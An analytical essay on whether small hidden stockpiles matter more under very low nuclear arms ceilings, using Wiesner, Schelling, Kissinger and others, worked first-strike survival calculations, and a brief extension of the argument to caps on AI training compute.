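# Cheating under deep arms and AI limits: why small hidden gains may matter more when permitted levels are low

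## The claim and the terms it needs

Arms-control agreements usually set a ceiling on how many of some weapon each party may have. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, and more treaties followed. The latest, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. *Three Strikes* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists the expiry of this last US–Russian agreement among the troubles surrounding the May 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

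Some proposals for a successor set much lower limits, and some go to zero. A deep limit is a ceiling far below what the parties had or could build. The worry is that a party might cheat by hiding weapons, or the material for making them, from inspectors. The lower the ceiling, the larger a hidden stock of a given size is relative to it, and so, according to this argument, the more a small violation matters. Strategists have disputed this since about 1960, when Jerome Wiesner proposed keeping a minimum force partly as insurance against hidden weapons. The same worry seems to apply to agreements that would limit the computing used to train artificial intelligence.

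Suppose a party hides fifty nuclear weapons. Under a ceiling of 5,000, they add 1% to its permitted arsenal. Under a ceiling of 500 they add 10%, and under a ceiling of 50 they add 100%, giving the violator twice its declared force. Under a ceiling of zero, the percentage is undefined and the violator has a monopoly.

The example assumes that the number of hidden weapons stays at fifty when the permitted level falls. Fifty weapons may be harder to hide when inspectors have only a handful of lawful sites to watch. But a lower treaty limit does not by itself reduce the weapons and material left over from a large old arsenal.

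### From a ratio to an advantage

The value of fifty extra weapons depends on what their owner could do with them. The use that has most worried strategists is a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, argued in his 1983 Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control* that a side that destroyed its adversary's means of retaliation could impose its terms, and that the adversary, foreseeing this, might fire first. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, even an attacker with accurate missiles would probably want two warheads for each target, to allow for failures and misses.

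We can apply that rule to a ceiling of 50. If the honest party keeps its 50 weapons on single-warhead missiles in 50 silos, a violator with 50 declared and 50 hidden weapons has exactly two for each silo. If the honest party instead keeps its weapons on submarines that the violator cannot find, the ratio is still two to one, but the hidden 50 can only be aimed at cities and bases that the declared 50 already threatened.

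A survivable force is one that an attacker cannot expect to destroy in a first strike. Submarines at sea are the standard example. Erästö (2022), in *Revisiting 'Minimal Nuclear Deterrence'*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two main ways to make a force survivable: concealing weapons on submarines, mobile launchers or stealthy aircraft, and hardening, which means putting them in reinforced underground sites. She argues that survivability depends mainly on the quality and arrangement of the weapons and much less on their number. Number still matters somewhat, because a few dozen weapons are an easier target than several thousand. Erästö accepts that some redundancy is necessary and that newer military technology has made a small force's survival less certain.

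Counting weapons without asking where they are has misled people before. In *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, the summary of a Cornell University project, Reppy and Kelleher (2017) recall the American debate of the 1980s over whether land-based missiles could survive a Soviet attack. Participants described many doomsday scenarios but hardly mentioned the submarines that could have guaranteed retaliation by themselves.

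Minimum deterrence is the policy of relying on a small nuclear force that can still retaliate after an attack. Erästö reports from earlier work that the smallest such force is in theory two weapons, one that the adversary might destroy and one that it knows it cannot, though hardly anyone would settle for two in practice. Cimbala and Korb (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, place minimum deterrence somewhere between abolition and the Cold War policy of assured destruction, which relied on thousands of deployed warheads. Their version usually needs hundreds, with none on high alert in peacetime. They calculate that a mixed American force under a ceiling of 500 warheads could retaliate with more than 300 if it was on crisis alert when attacked.

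The key quantity for cheating is the decisive margin, M, which is the smallest hidden advantage that would let a violator disarm, coerce or permanently outpace the others. Let H be the largest stock that a party could hide without timely discovery. An agreement is safe against hidden stocks as long as M is larger than H. Kissinger came close to this condition in his essay when he wrote that the ceiling should be high enough that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm it. The Nixon administration spent much of 1969 and 1970 trying to work out the lowest level that met this standard.

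Both M and H can change with the ceiling. The claim about deep limits is that M falls faster than H as the ceiling comes down, and at some point drops below H. In the silo example, M equals the ceiling because the violator needs two weapons for each of the other side's and is allowed only one. Fifty hidden weapons are therefore decisive under a ceiling of 50 but far from decisive under a ceiling of 500. If the violator cannot find the other side's weapons, no number of extra warheads will disarm the other side, and M has to be based on some other advantage, such as an ability to intimidate.

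Verification means judging from inspections, records and intelligence whether parties keep an agreement. It affects H, but it need not detect every violation. *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the US–Soviet treaty of that name, set the test as detecting a covert deployment large enough to matter strategically, early enough to respond. That standard is much easier to meet than perfect accounting when M is a thousand weapons, but it is close to perfect accounting when M is five.

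Breakout means exceeding a limit, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage before others can respond. It is a broader idea than a hidden stock, and speed matters as much as secrecy. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated that without New START's limits the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Neither would have to hide anything, because New START never limited warheads in storage. If the limit were zero, a hidden stock and a fast breakout would be much the same, since even a few concealed weapons would give their owner a head start in any race to rebuild.

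### How low "low numbers" are

The nuclear powers of 1986 had more than 64,000 weapons between them. Reppy and Kelleher put the total for 2016 at about 8,900, leaving out warheads that were awaiting dismantlement, and decline to call that low. They offer several benchmarks:

- **1,000 for each of the two largest powers**, a figure in wide circulation as the next step after New START.
- **500 each**, which Robert McNamara, a former US secretary of defense, thought sufficient. Reppy and Kelleher start their own analysis here, because 500 would leave both countries able to destroy each other.
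- **The low hundreds**, roughly 100 to 300, where most of the other nuclear states stood in 2017.
- **Zero.**

Other writers mostly stay within this range. The proposals for a minimum American arsenal that Erästö collects run from a few hundred warheads to 1,000, including one for 311. Cimbala and Korb would allow the United States, Russia and China up to 1,000 deployed strategic weapons each and other nuclear states up to 500. The public may have a lower figure in mind. In a 2004 poll that Reppy and Kelleher cite, the median American guess at the size of the US arsenal was 200, when the true figure was above 8,500.

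The strategic problem changes as arsenals shrink. Reppy and Kelleher expect that, somewhere near 500, the United States and Russia would have to bring the smaller nuclear powers into the negotiation. They also report George Lewis's argument that missile defences become a serious difficulty below 500, because a defence that could stop only a small part of a large attack might stop most of the weapons a small force had left after a first strike. Such defences lower M most for the side with the smallest surviving force.

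It also matters which weapons the ceiling counts. New START counted deployed warheads, but Erästö gives the full military stockpiles of 2021 as 4,495 for Russia and 3,800 for the United States. Fifty hidden weapons are about 3% of New START's 1,550 and a little over 1% of the American stockpile. If a treaty limited deployed warheads to 500 but left thousands in storage, fifty hidden weapons would be a minor concern beside the lawful reserve. Erästö thinks that applying the term "minimum deterrence" to deployed warheads alone stretches it too far. For the question of cheating she is surely right, because the claim about deep limits applies fully only if the ceiling covers all warheads, including those in storage.

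### Value, temptation and fear

People who say that deep limits invite cheating may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The value of cheating is what a violator gains if the cheating succeeds. The fifty-weapon example is only about this value. The value of cheating very probably rises as the permitted level approaches zero, though the silo and submarine cases suggest that it can stay nearly constant through large reductions if the honest party's force can survive an attack.

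Temptation is the value of cheating after allowing for the risk of getting caught. Let G be the gain from successful cheating, C the cost of exposure, and p the chance that others discover the violation in time. A government that weighs only these cheats when (1 − p)G is greater than pC, or equivalently when p is below G/(G + C). If gain and cost are equal, inspectors deter cheating once they have a 50% chance of catching it in time. If a deeper limit triples the gain and changes nothing else, they need a 75% chance.

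But a deeper limit would probably also raise C. A stray warhead in a bunker might be a clerical error under a ceiling of 5,000, but under a ceiling of zero it is proof of a violation, and the other parties have far more reason to react harshly. If C triples along with G, the inspectors again need an even chance of detection. So temptation could rise, fall or stay the same as value rises, and the fifty-weapon example doesn't show which.

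Fear is different again, because it can arise without a violator. Reppy and Kelleher quote James Acton's definition of strategic stability, on which a situation is stable only if neither side "has or perceives" an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. A perceived incentive is therefore enough to make a situation unstable. The best-known picture of where this could lead comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought a responsible government would make sure it had such material in a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same. Each would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament and a list of the others' facilities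 to attack, even if none of them actually had any plutonium.

Schelling's argument is about a world with no nuclear weapons, and it does not transfer easily to a limit of 500. He thought drastic reductions made sense. He was also reasoning from scenarios, and complained that he had not seen anyone analyze them in the detail they needed.

A government that suspects its rivals of hiding weapons has a reason to hide some of its own as insurance, even if it has no wish to coerce anybody. G in the inequality above then includes the disaster avoided as well as the advantage gained.

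### The terms for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that adjusts these numbers step by step as it works through data. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours if they never idled. A hundred of the same chips would take about twelve days, so someone trying to avoid notice could use fewer chips for longer.

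A compute cap limits the FLOP used to train a model, or the chips that a party may hold or run together. A capability cap limits what an AI system may be able to do, as judged by tests. A model can exceed a capability cap while staying under a compute cap, because better methods get more out of the same computation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying a run's FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^25 effective FLOP.

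The fifty-weapon example has a rough counterpart in AI. Suppose a party could secretly carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP. (This figure is only illustrative; the possible size of a hidden run would have to be calculated.) That is 1% of a cap of 10^27, 10% of a cap of 10^26 and ten times a cap of 10^24. But a secret model does not add to a lawful one the way hidden weapons add to a declared arsenal. Under the 10^27 cap, the secret model would, with equal methods, be worse than the models everyone may train openly, so its owner would gain little. Under the 10^24 cap, it would have ten times the training compute of any lawful rival. The secret run therefore has almost no value until the cap falls below what a party can hide, after which its value starts to rise.

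A tenfold advantage in training compute is decisive only if the resulting system would let its owner disarm, coerce or permanently outpace the others, and the FLOP count does not show whether it would. It is also unclear what would protect a party that kept the agreement from one that did not, as submarines do in the nuclear case. A limit of zero also means something different for AI, because a ban on new training would leave the parties with the models they already had unless they agreed to give those up too.

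### The main objections

Critics dispute the claim on several grounds. A small hidden stock loses most of its value at any ceiling that lets the other side keep a force able to survive an attack. Even if the other side's weapons are vulnerable, an attacker may not dare to strike when it cannot be sure of destroying them all, a condition Erästö calls first-strike uncertainty. Having fewer lawful weapons and sites may make unlawful ones easier to spot, which would reduce the temptation to cheat even as the value of cheating rose. If no one had nuclear weapons, former nuclear powers could deter one another by promising to rearm as soon as anyone else did, a possibility Schelling himself raised. Nuclear superiority may bring little advantage, though the scholars Cimbala and Korb cite disagree. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that states rarely act as if it helps them coerce others, while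 Matthew Kroenig finds that it makes them readier to run risks. Reppy and Kelleher, drawing on Harald Müller's work, argue that countries that had managed to disarm so far would no longer have the relations they have today. Today's suspicions may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave. For AI, the comparison depends on how much capability additional training adds and how long a lead would last once others knew of it.

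## Strategic arguments about small hidden forces

*Comprehensive Arms-Limitation Systems* (Wiesner, 1960) looked for a way out of the deadlock that had held up disarmament talks through the 1950s. Its author, Jerome Wiesner, was an electrical engineer at MIT who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. The Soviet government wanted large cuts before it let in many inspectors, because it feared they would act as spies. Western governments feared hidden weapons and wanted nearly perfect inspection before they cut anything. In 1955 Western governments withdrew their own disarmament proposals, because some American experts had come to doubt that anyone could solve the problem of a secret nuclear stockpile.

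### How inspection sets the size of a safe force

Wiesner proposed that both sides keep some missiles, with the number depending on how good inspection was. He reasoned that an attacker would have to fire several missiles to destroy each one protected in a concrete silo or on a moving submarine. He could easily imagine a ratio of ten to one or more, though his worked example, with 200 missiles on each side, came out at five to one.

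Under an equal ceiling, an attacker can get those extra missiles only by hiding them. The number it can hide depends on how good the inspectors are, so each level of inspection has its own smallest safe force. The parties could start with fairly large forces and light inspection, which would ease the Soviet fear of spies, and then cut further as the inspectors gained access and experience.

Suppose each party may keep N missiles and an attacker needs r missiles to destroy one. The attacker needs rN missiles to destroy the other party's force and lawfully has N, so the decisive margin M is (r − 1)N. The agreement is safe when M is larger than the largest hidden stock H, which means N must be larger than H/(r − 1). If a party could hide 90 missiles, any force above 10 is safe at a ratio of ten to one, but the force must be above 90 at two to one. If a defender needs ten missiles to survive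 so that it can retaliate convincingly, it needs just over 21 missiles in the first case and just over 110 in the second. Halving H reduces the smallest safe force in every case.

The result is very sensitive to r, so Wiesner warned readers to be suspicious of such calculations. They depend on the accuracy of the attacker's missiles, which is hard to determine and changes as missiles develop. By 1983 Kissinger was using a rule of two warheads per target, and a missile with several warheads can threaten more than one silo. The trade-off for missiles in known silos is therefore much less favourable than it looked in 1960. There is no meaningful r for submarines that the attacker cannot find. Wiesner also wanted the treaty to forbid any good missile defence, because it would undermine the arrangement.

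Warheads were harder to count than missiles. The two sides had been making nuclear material for years, and Wiesner reported an estimate that physical methods of checking past production would leave an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large weapons. He thought more research could greatly reduce this. He also had some hope for what he called psychological inspection, which included rewards for informants, interrogation of key people and lie detectors, but he thought it was too early to rely on it. New production worried him less, because a party could probably make or divert only enough material for a very few bombs a year without anyone noticing. Because of the old stock, he felt strongly that each side should keep a small deterrent until it had real confidence in the inspectors.

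A party that hides a warhead also needs some way to deliver it. Wiesner therefore wanted limits on both warheads and missiles, so that good control of one would make up for uncertainty about the other. Five hundred secret warheads would not destroy 200 silos if their owner had no secret missiles to put them on. This argument is sound for a disarming strike but less convincing for a threat to a few cities, because ordinary aircraft or ships can carry a bomb to a city.

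He suggested starting with 200 to 500 missiles in one place, and a little later with 100 to 400 large weapons carried by missiles or aircraft. He offered these figures as illustrations and did not derive them from the uncertainty about stockpiles. He did mention separate studies by the US Army and Navy, both of which found that 200 fairly secure missiles would be an adequate deterrent even without an agreement.

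How many missiles had to survive an attack depended on what one believed about Soviet leaders. Some specialists thought these leaders would give up a third of their population and most of their cities in exchange for world domination, so deterring them would take one or two hundred surviving missiles. Wiesner thought the leaders then in power would not risk their major cities unless they faced a very serious threat, so believing that any missiles would survive would be enough to deter them. Hidden missiles would be decisive on the first view once they could reduce the survivors below a hundred or so, but on Wiesner's view they would have to destroy practically everything.

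This reasoning makes zero a special case, but it does not show that small forces are unsafe in general. H never quite reaches zero, however good the inspection, so the formula never gives zero as a safe force. Wiesner accepted this and thought the last step to zero would need either an international security force under a system of law or a great reduction in tension beforehand.

### Small forces and exposure to violations

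The worry about deep cuts is that a balance between small forces is easier to upset, and easier to misjudge, than one between large forces. Strategists sometimes call this the instability of small numbers, a phrase the political scientist Charles Glaser used in the title of his chapter in Michael May's collection *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus* (2008).

Suppose each government can estimate the other's weapons to within 40. That uncertainty hardly matters under a ceiling of 1,000, but under a ceiling of 40 the rival might have twice its permitted force. A government that plans for the worst will want 40 more weapons, and its rival has the same uncertainty and the same reason to want them. If both hide extra weapons, both would violate the treaty and neither would be ahead. Wiesner noticed that when survival seems to be at stake, each side reads the other's statements in the most threatening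 way it can, a habit that drives this kind of planning.

The example depends on both uncertainty and worst-case planning. A government whose 40 weapons are safely at sea is in little danger if it misjudges whether its rival has 40 or 80. So instability is greatest when forces are both small and vulnerable, or when a government cares about equality for political reasons.

Later critics of minimum deterrence applied the worry about cheating to Russia. When experts in NATO countries considered a limit of 1,000 or fewer weapons on each side, some listed greater vulnerability to Russian violations among the risks. As part of the remedy, they proposed that the United States stay ready to rebuild its forces quickly. That readiness would help if Russia cheated, but Russian planners might reasonably see it as preparation for an American breakout.

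The critics can point to the presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992, described in *Minimum Deterrence, Nonproliferation and Arms Reductions*, an undated critique of proposals for very low US force levels. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for use in battle) and half of its ship-launched ones. Mikhail Gorbachev announced broadly similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin followed in January 1992. Nobody verified the cuts. The two sides exchanged progress reports instead, but after about a year Russia began repeating its old reports, and both sides quietly stopped exchanging them.

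The critique concludes that the United States kept all its promises and Russia did not. That is probably right, and a US congressional commission also judged in 2009 that Russia was no longer complying. But the critique also says there is little information about what Russia did. It relies partly on a boastful *Pravda* article that gave Russia 5,000 tactical weapons, while a Western estimate of 2014 counted roughly 2,000 operational ones. The United States had 150 to 200 deployed.

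This episode gives little support to the claim about deep limits. The pledges were informal and had no inspectors, so they are weak evidence about cheating under a verified treaty. The Russian surplus also did not stop the United States from making further cuts. In 2010 the United States decided to give up its last tactical weapons at sea, which suggests that it did not consider the gap decisive when it had thousands of other weapons. If both countries had been limited to 500 weapons of all types, an unacknowledged 2,000 would have been four times the limit and much more alarming. Even then, most of these weapons could not have reached silos in the United States, and the danger would have been mainly to Europe.

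Acton (2011), in *Deterrence During Disarmament*, argues that numbers matter much less than these arguments suggest. He interviewed influential people in Russia and the United States about their fears and concluded that arsenal size has little to do with many of the problems people blame on low numbers. His evidence includes the history of the United States and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, and of China, France and Britain over a longer period.

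China seems to be the best example for his argument. It kept a small nuclear force for decades beside two much larger ones, and had no nuclear ally to rely on after its break with Moscow. Its rivals' open advantage was far larger than any a party could hope to hide under a treaty, yet neither tried to disarm it. China's position remained tenable against thousands of declared weapons, so fifty secret ones would probably not make a similar force untenable.

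The comparison with China is weaker because China had accepted no limit on its forces, so it could respond to a suspicion by building more. A state at its treaty limit would have to break or leave the treaty to do the same. Small forces under a deep limit therefore have less room for error than China had, although a state could regain some of it by choosing submarines or mobile missiles from the start.

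### Zero as a race to rebuild

Schelling wrote about disarmament to zero in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, and again in 2009. By then Kissinger and three other senior American figures had called for abolishing nuclear weapons, and a study by George Perkovich and James Acton had drawn 17 papers in response from around the world. Schelling named only two pieces that openly questioned the goal of zero, and Glaser's chapter was one of them.

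Schelling did not think there was a clear line between having nuclear weapons and not having them. In 1976 he compared India's bomb to Switzerland's army, which in his view did not really exist but could exist tomorrow if the Swiss decided on it today. A proper description of a disarmed country would be a timetable showing how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. He guessed that India, having already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

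The advantage of a hidden stock when no weapons are permitted therefore depends on what its owner can do before the others catch up. Suppose the honest countries need eight weeks to assemble their first weapons and the violator has ten weapons ready. The violator is then the only nuclear power for eight weeks. Schelling thought it might bomb the others' rebuilding sites while it continued to arm and demanded surrender. It might instead threaten to bomb the sites unless the others let its agents in to find and disable them, or it might strike at their leaders. He also thought the parties might agree to rearm together, each up to a small deterrent, under their existing inspection system.

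The honest countries could shorten the eight weeks by keeping engineers, parts and material ready, which would reduce the value of the violator's head start. But each of them would then always be closer to a bomb, and in a crisis the others would have less time to find out whether its preparations were innocent. So the measures that reduce the reward for cheating also make false alarms more likely, and the best balance is not obvious.

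Critics have questioned how easy the hiding would be. A government that meant to rely on a lump of plutonium in a refrigerator would also have to guard it and keep specialists in practice at turning it into weapons. Inspectors could look for the guards, fences and rehearsals, and states would hardly have disarmed without giving inspectors far more access than they have now. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling on an arms-control blog, Bollfrass (2009) argued that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon.

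These objections probably reduce H at zero. The relevant H is the number of weapons a party could use within days, which is likely smaller than the number its hidden plutonium could supply. But the two countries Bollfrass leaves on the list have the most to hide and the longest history of rivalry.

### Whether a secret weapon can coerce

Perhaps the most natural reply to the fear of nuclear blackmail is that a secret weapon cannot frighten anyone. To get concessions, the violator has to reveal what it has, and other countries can then rearm, combine against it or attack. Bollfrass adds that the blackmail would achieve little anyway. He draws on the historian Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded and facing defeat. Bollfrass also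 expects that countries that had given up nuclear weapons would have arrangements in place for a quick conventional response to any violation.

The reply works very well at a ceiling of a few hundred warheads, provided the honest side's weapons can survive an attack. A violator that revealed fifty extra warheads would prove it had cheated and still face retaliation.

The argument is weaker when the permitted level is zero. In Schelling's scenario, the violator can bomb the rebuilding sites without threatening anyone first, so the need to reveal its weapons protects no one until they have exploded. A conventional military response is also doubtful, because governments would have to send forces against a country that had just shown it had at least one nuclear weapon, without knowing how many more it had. If the old records allowed for anything between a few dozen and several hundred, the violator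 could benefit from that uncertainty even if it had only three. But it might have trouble convincing anyone that it had those three. Testing one would settle the matter but use up a third of its stock.

Atlanta and Richmond show that a government determined to fight can go on after it loses cities, but not that a government would rather lose several cities in an afternoon than give way on some lesser issue. A closer precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear superiority rarely helps states to coerce others. But Washington never made an ultimatum of the sort Schelling describes, so the case shows that a monopoly does not produce concessions automatically but gives little evidence of what a ruthless owner could extract in eight weeks.

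### Suspicion on both sides

If every government kept some hidden material in reserve, as Schelling expected, no violator could be sure of its monopoly. It might destroy its rival's known sites and then find that the rival had a few bombs in storage.

Even a small doubt about whether the victim has hidden weapons could be enough to deter an attack. The inequality for the temptation to cheat applies here too, with the chance of detection replaced by q, the violator's estimate of the chance that its victim has hidden weapons and will use them in reply. If V is the value of a successful attack and L is the loss from retaliation, the attack is worth making only if q is below V/(V + L). If losing several cities is twenty times as bad as success is good, the attack stops being worthwhile once q is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An estimate like the 1960 one of 50 to 500 weapons would leave far more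 doubt than that about either superpower.

So uncertainty about old stockpiles, which Wiesner treated as the main technical obstacle to disarmament, may also provide some deterrence after disarmament. There are a few reasons not to rely on this too heavily.

The protection goes to countries that others suspect of cheating. Other governments are likely to believe a declaration of zero from a country with a free press, many potential whistle-blowers and a good record with inspectors. Its q would be low because it was honest. In 1960 Western experts worried that a closed Soviet Union could secretly build a decisive missile force, and they had much less reason to think that Moscow had the same worry about them. If Bollfrass is right that only two countries could hide enough material, suspicion does not protect China, France, Britain or any other country.

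Suspicion also strengthens the honest party's reason to hide weapons as insurance, since it gets the blame for cheating anyway.

Finally, a violator that is unsure whether its rival has hidden weapons may decide to wait, but in a crisis it may fear that the rival is about to use them. The calculation above compares attacking with peace. If a government thinks the alternative to attacking is being attacked, waiting looks much worse, and a higher q may no longer restrain it. This is why Schelling expected the urge to strike first to dominate. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, but mutual suspicion would probably discourage a planned attack in calm times and could easily do harm in a crisis.

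### Whether good relations would remove the temptation

The most ambitious reply is that states able to agree on very deep cuts would not want to cheat. Wiesner reported an early Soviet version of this argument. Western negotiators wanted an international force in place before national forces disappeared, because a violator might otherwise build nuclear weapons before anyone could respond. Soviet negotiators answered that others would detect a large secret build-up in time. They added that agreements could work only if the great powers preferred them to an arms race, in which case they would keep them. Wiesner had some sympathy with this view because he found it hard to believe that a country would scrap much of a force it had worked hard to build and then start the race again.

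Bollfrass made the same point about abolition. He argued that disarmed powers would need a stable arrangement between them, though not perfect harmony, and called this arrangement "a given" because they could not have disarmed without it. Harald Müller similarly objected that today's suspicions are a poor guide to a disarmed world. A government that still expected a major war would presumably stop reducing at fifty or a few hundred weapons.

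The reply is a fair criticism of Schelling, who moves rather quickly from present rivalries to a future in which the same rivals have somehow agreed to disarm. But as an argument that disarmament would be safe, it comes close to assuming its conclusion. It infers that relations are good because the parties have disarmed, and then that disarmament is safe because relations are good. A state might instead sign because of cost or public pressure, or because it intends to cheat. A party with a secret stock has more to gain from everyone else's disarmament than an honest party does, so willingness to sign cannot by itself be evidence of good faith.

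A gradual process would make the argument less circular. If the parties went from 1,000 to 500 and then to 200, with inspection at every stage, each could judge the others by their conduct instead of assuming they were friendly. This is close to Wiesner's plan, in which the remaining missiles provide security while confidence grows. A gradual process would work well against a party that tried to build new weapons along the way, but less well against one that left some old warheads out of its first declaration, because that party could comply perfectly with every later step.

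Relations can also get worse after the cuts. *Minimum Deterrence, Nonproliferation and Arms Reductions* acknowledges that Gorbachev and Yeltsin put a very high value on good relations with the United States and NATO when they announced their reductions. Many Western observers assumed that Russia would eventually carry them out, since it had little military use for the weapons. Then NATO expanded to Russia's border, Vladimir Putin took a more aggressive line abroad, and the weapons began to look useful again. In 2009 Schelling himself saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers and thought prospects for further US and Russian cuts were good. New START followed and has now expired. May and his co-authors observed that uncertainty about the future is part of why every recognised nuclear power keeps its weapons, and those powers have had little reason since then to feel more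 certain.

The reply that relies on good relations is more believable for a limit of several hundred weapons than for zero, mainly because those relations matter less there. Parties that keep survivable forces can tolerate worse relations and some cheating while they decide how to respond. At zero, good relations would have to last for as long as hidden material stayed usable, and plutonium lasts for thousands of years. The reply is also awkward for supporters of abolition, because if relations ever became so good that nobody would think of hiding a weapon, openly held weapons would be much less dangerous too. The main remaining reasons to get rid of them would be accidents, theft and the chance that the good relations might end.

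## Attack calculations: how many hidden weapons change the outcome

Wiesner's ratio of attacking missiles to targets sets a fixed number of missiles for each silo, such as five. In practice some missiles miss and others fail, so analysts usually work with probabilities. Let p now be the chance that one warhead destroys its target silo. The silo survives that shot with probability 1 − p. If the shots succeed or fail independently, it survives k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. An attack that sends k warheads at each of N silos therefore leaves N(1 − p)^k standing on average.

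Wiesner illustrated this with a missile that must land within half a mile of its target and does so half the time. One missile has a 50% chance of destroying the target, two have 75%, three have 87.5% and four have about 94%, so the fourth adds only about six percentage points, compared with 50 for the first. An attacker can therefore destroy most of a force with fairly few missiles but needs many more to destroy the last few silos.

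### Wiesner's 200 missiles

In his main example, each side had 200 missiles in silos that could withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch (psi). The attacker's missiles had a median accuracy of one mile, so half would land within a mile of the aiming point. Wiesner calculated that the attacker would need 1,000 of them for a 0.9 probability of cutting the other side's force to 10. He did not give a value for p, but 0.5 produces a similar result. With five shots at each silo, about six of the 200 would survive on average, and the chance that no more than ten survive is about 95%. A p of 0.49 gives his 0.9 almost exactly.

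But with that accuracy, p = 0.5 requires a warhead that can destroy a silo from a mile away, and Wiesner had just written that a five-megaton bomb produces 300 psi at about 0.7 mile. The usual formula is p = 1 − 0.5^((R/A)²), where R is the distance at which the warhead destroys the silo and A is the median accuracy. With R at 0.7 and A at 1, p is about 0.29, and the same 1,000 missiles leave about 37 silos. The attacker would need about 2,000 missiles to leave only six. Wiesner did not state the size of the attacking warhead, so he may have had a larger one in mind; about 15 megatons would give p = 0.5.

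Accuracy matters so much because the formula squares it. If the five-megaton missiles had a median accuracy of half a mile, p would be about 0.74 and the 1,000 missiles would leave 0.2 silos on average instead of 37. Stronger silos lower p. Leitenberg (2026), in a paper that discusses the Soviet Union in the present tense, judged that a moderately accurate American missile might do well against a 300 psi silo but probably not against one that could withstand 2,000 psi. In Wiesner's example, that much hardening would reduce p from 0.29 to roughly 0.09.

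### One hundred hidden missiles

Suppose a treaty allows each side N missiles with one warhead apiece, and the honest side keeps all of its missiles in silos. The violator successfully hides 100 more from inspectors, then attacks without warning. It fires everything it has, spreading the warheads as evenly as it can across the silos. With p = 0.5, the average results are as follows.

| Ceiling (N) | Survivors if the attacker has no hidden missiles | Survivors if it has 100 | Share of survivors lost to cheating | Hidden missiles needed to leave one survivor |
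|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 475 | 5% | about 9,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 75 | 25% | about 1,340 |
| 50 | 25 | about 6 | 75% | about 240 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 97% | about 70 |

Under a ceiling of 1,000, the violator can send two warheads at each of 100 silos and one at each of the other 900. Under a ceiling of 20, it can send six at every silo.

A rival's 100 hidden missiles destroy 25 extra silos at a ceiling of 1,000 or 200, about 19 at 50 and about 10 at 20. But as the ceiling falls, they destroy a larger share of the silos that would otherwise have survived, so the danger depends on how many survivors the honest side needs. If it needs ten, a ceiling of 20 is enough against an honest rival, but it has to be 60 against a rival with the hidden missiles. If it needs 100, as some of the specialists Wiesner described would have wanted, the ceiling has to rise from 200 to 250.

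The last column gives the decisive margin M for a violator that would attack once it expected a single survivor. M falls faster than the ceiling, from about nine times N at a ceiling of 1,000 to about three and a half times N at 20. So the claim about deep limits holds for M when every weapon is in a silo. The estimate Wiesner reported in 1960 left 50 to 500 large weapons in doubt. If a violator had 500 hidden warheads and missiles to carry them, M would fall below H at a ceiling of about 90.

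A government risking its cities might want better odds than those in the table. When an attack leaves one survivor on average, there is nearly a two-in-three chance that at least one missile survives. Even in the table's most lopsided case, with six warheads for each of 20 silos, the chance is 27%. To be 95% sure of destroying every missile, the violator would need about 150 hidden missiles under a ceiling of 20 and about 450 under a ceiling of 50, about twice the table's figures. These numbers assume that p is correct and that the missiles fail independently. If the violator had not dared to test the hidden missiles, a fault they shared could ruin the attack.

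The figures in the table are also for missiles with one warhead each. If each lawful missile carried three, a party with 50 missiles could send three warheads at each of the other side's 50 silos and destroy all but about six, without having any hidden weapons. A treaty that limits missiles but lets them carry several warheads can therefore do as much harm as the cheating in the table.

Two other assumptions favour the attacker. One is that it fires all its weapons, which would leave it with nothing to threaten the survivors or a third country. The other is that the honest side waits for the warheads to land. A country with good early-warning satellites could launch its missiles while the attack was on its way, and the attacker would hit empty silos. Launching early would protect even a small force, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. An attacker with few targets might also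 try to blind the satellites first.

### Weapons that the attacker cannot find

Cheating matters much less if some of the honest side's missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find. Under the ceiling of 50, with 25 missiles at sea and 25 in silos, the violator can send six of its 150 warheads at each silo and destroy nearly all the missiles there, but the 25 at sea survive. Without cheating, about 31 would have survived. Under a ceiling of 20 with the same split, cheating reduces the survivors from about 12 to 10. Giving the violator another thousand hidden missiles would make no difference in either case.

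Some weapons are hard, but not impossible, to find. Let f be the chance that the violator finds a given launcher. Extra warheads are useless against a launcher it has not found, unless the area where the launcher might be is small enough to cover with warheads. Otherwise, at least N(1 − f) of the N launchers survive on average, however many weapons the violator has hidden. If f is 0.8 and N is 50, at least ten survive. The violator would gain much more from raising f to 0.95 than from hiding another hundred warheads. The most worrying hidden advantage might therefore be a way of tracking submarines, which a ceiling on warheads would not cover.

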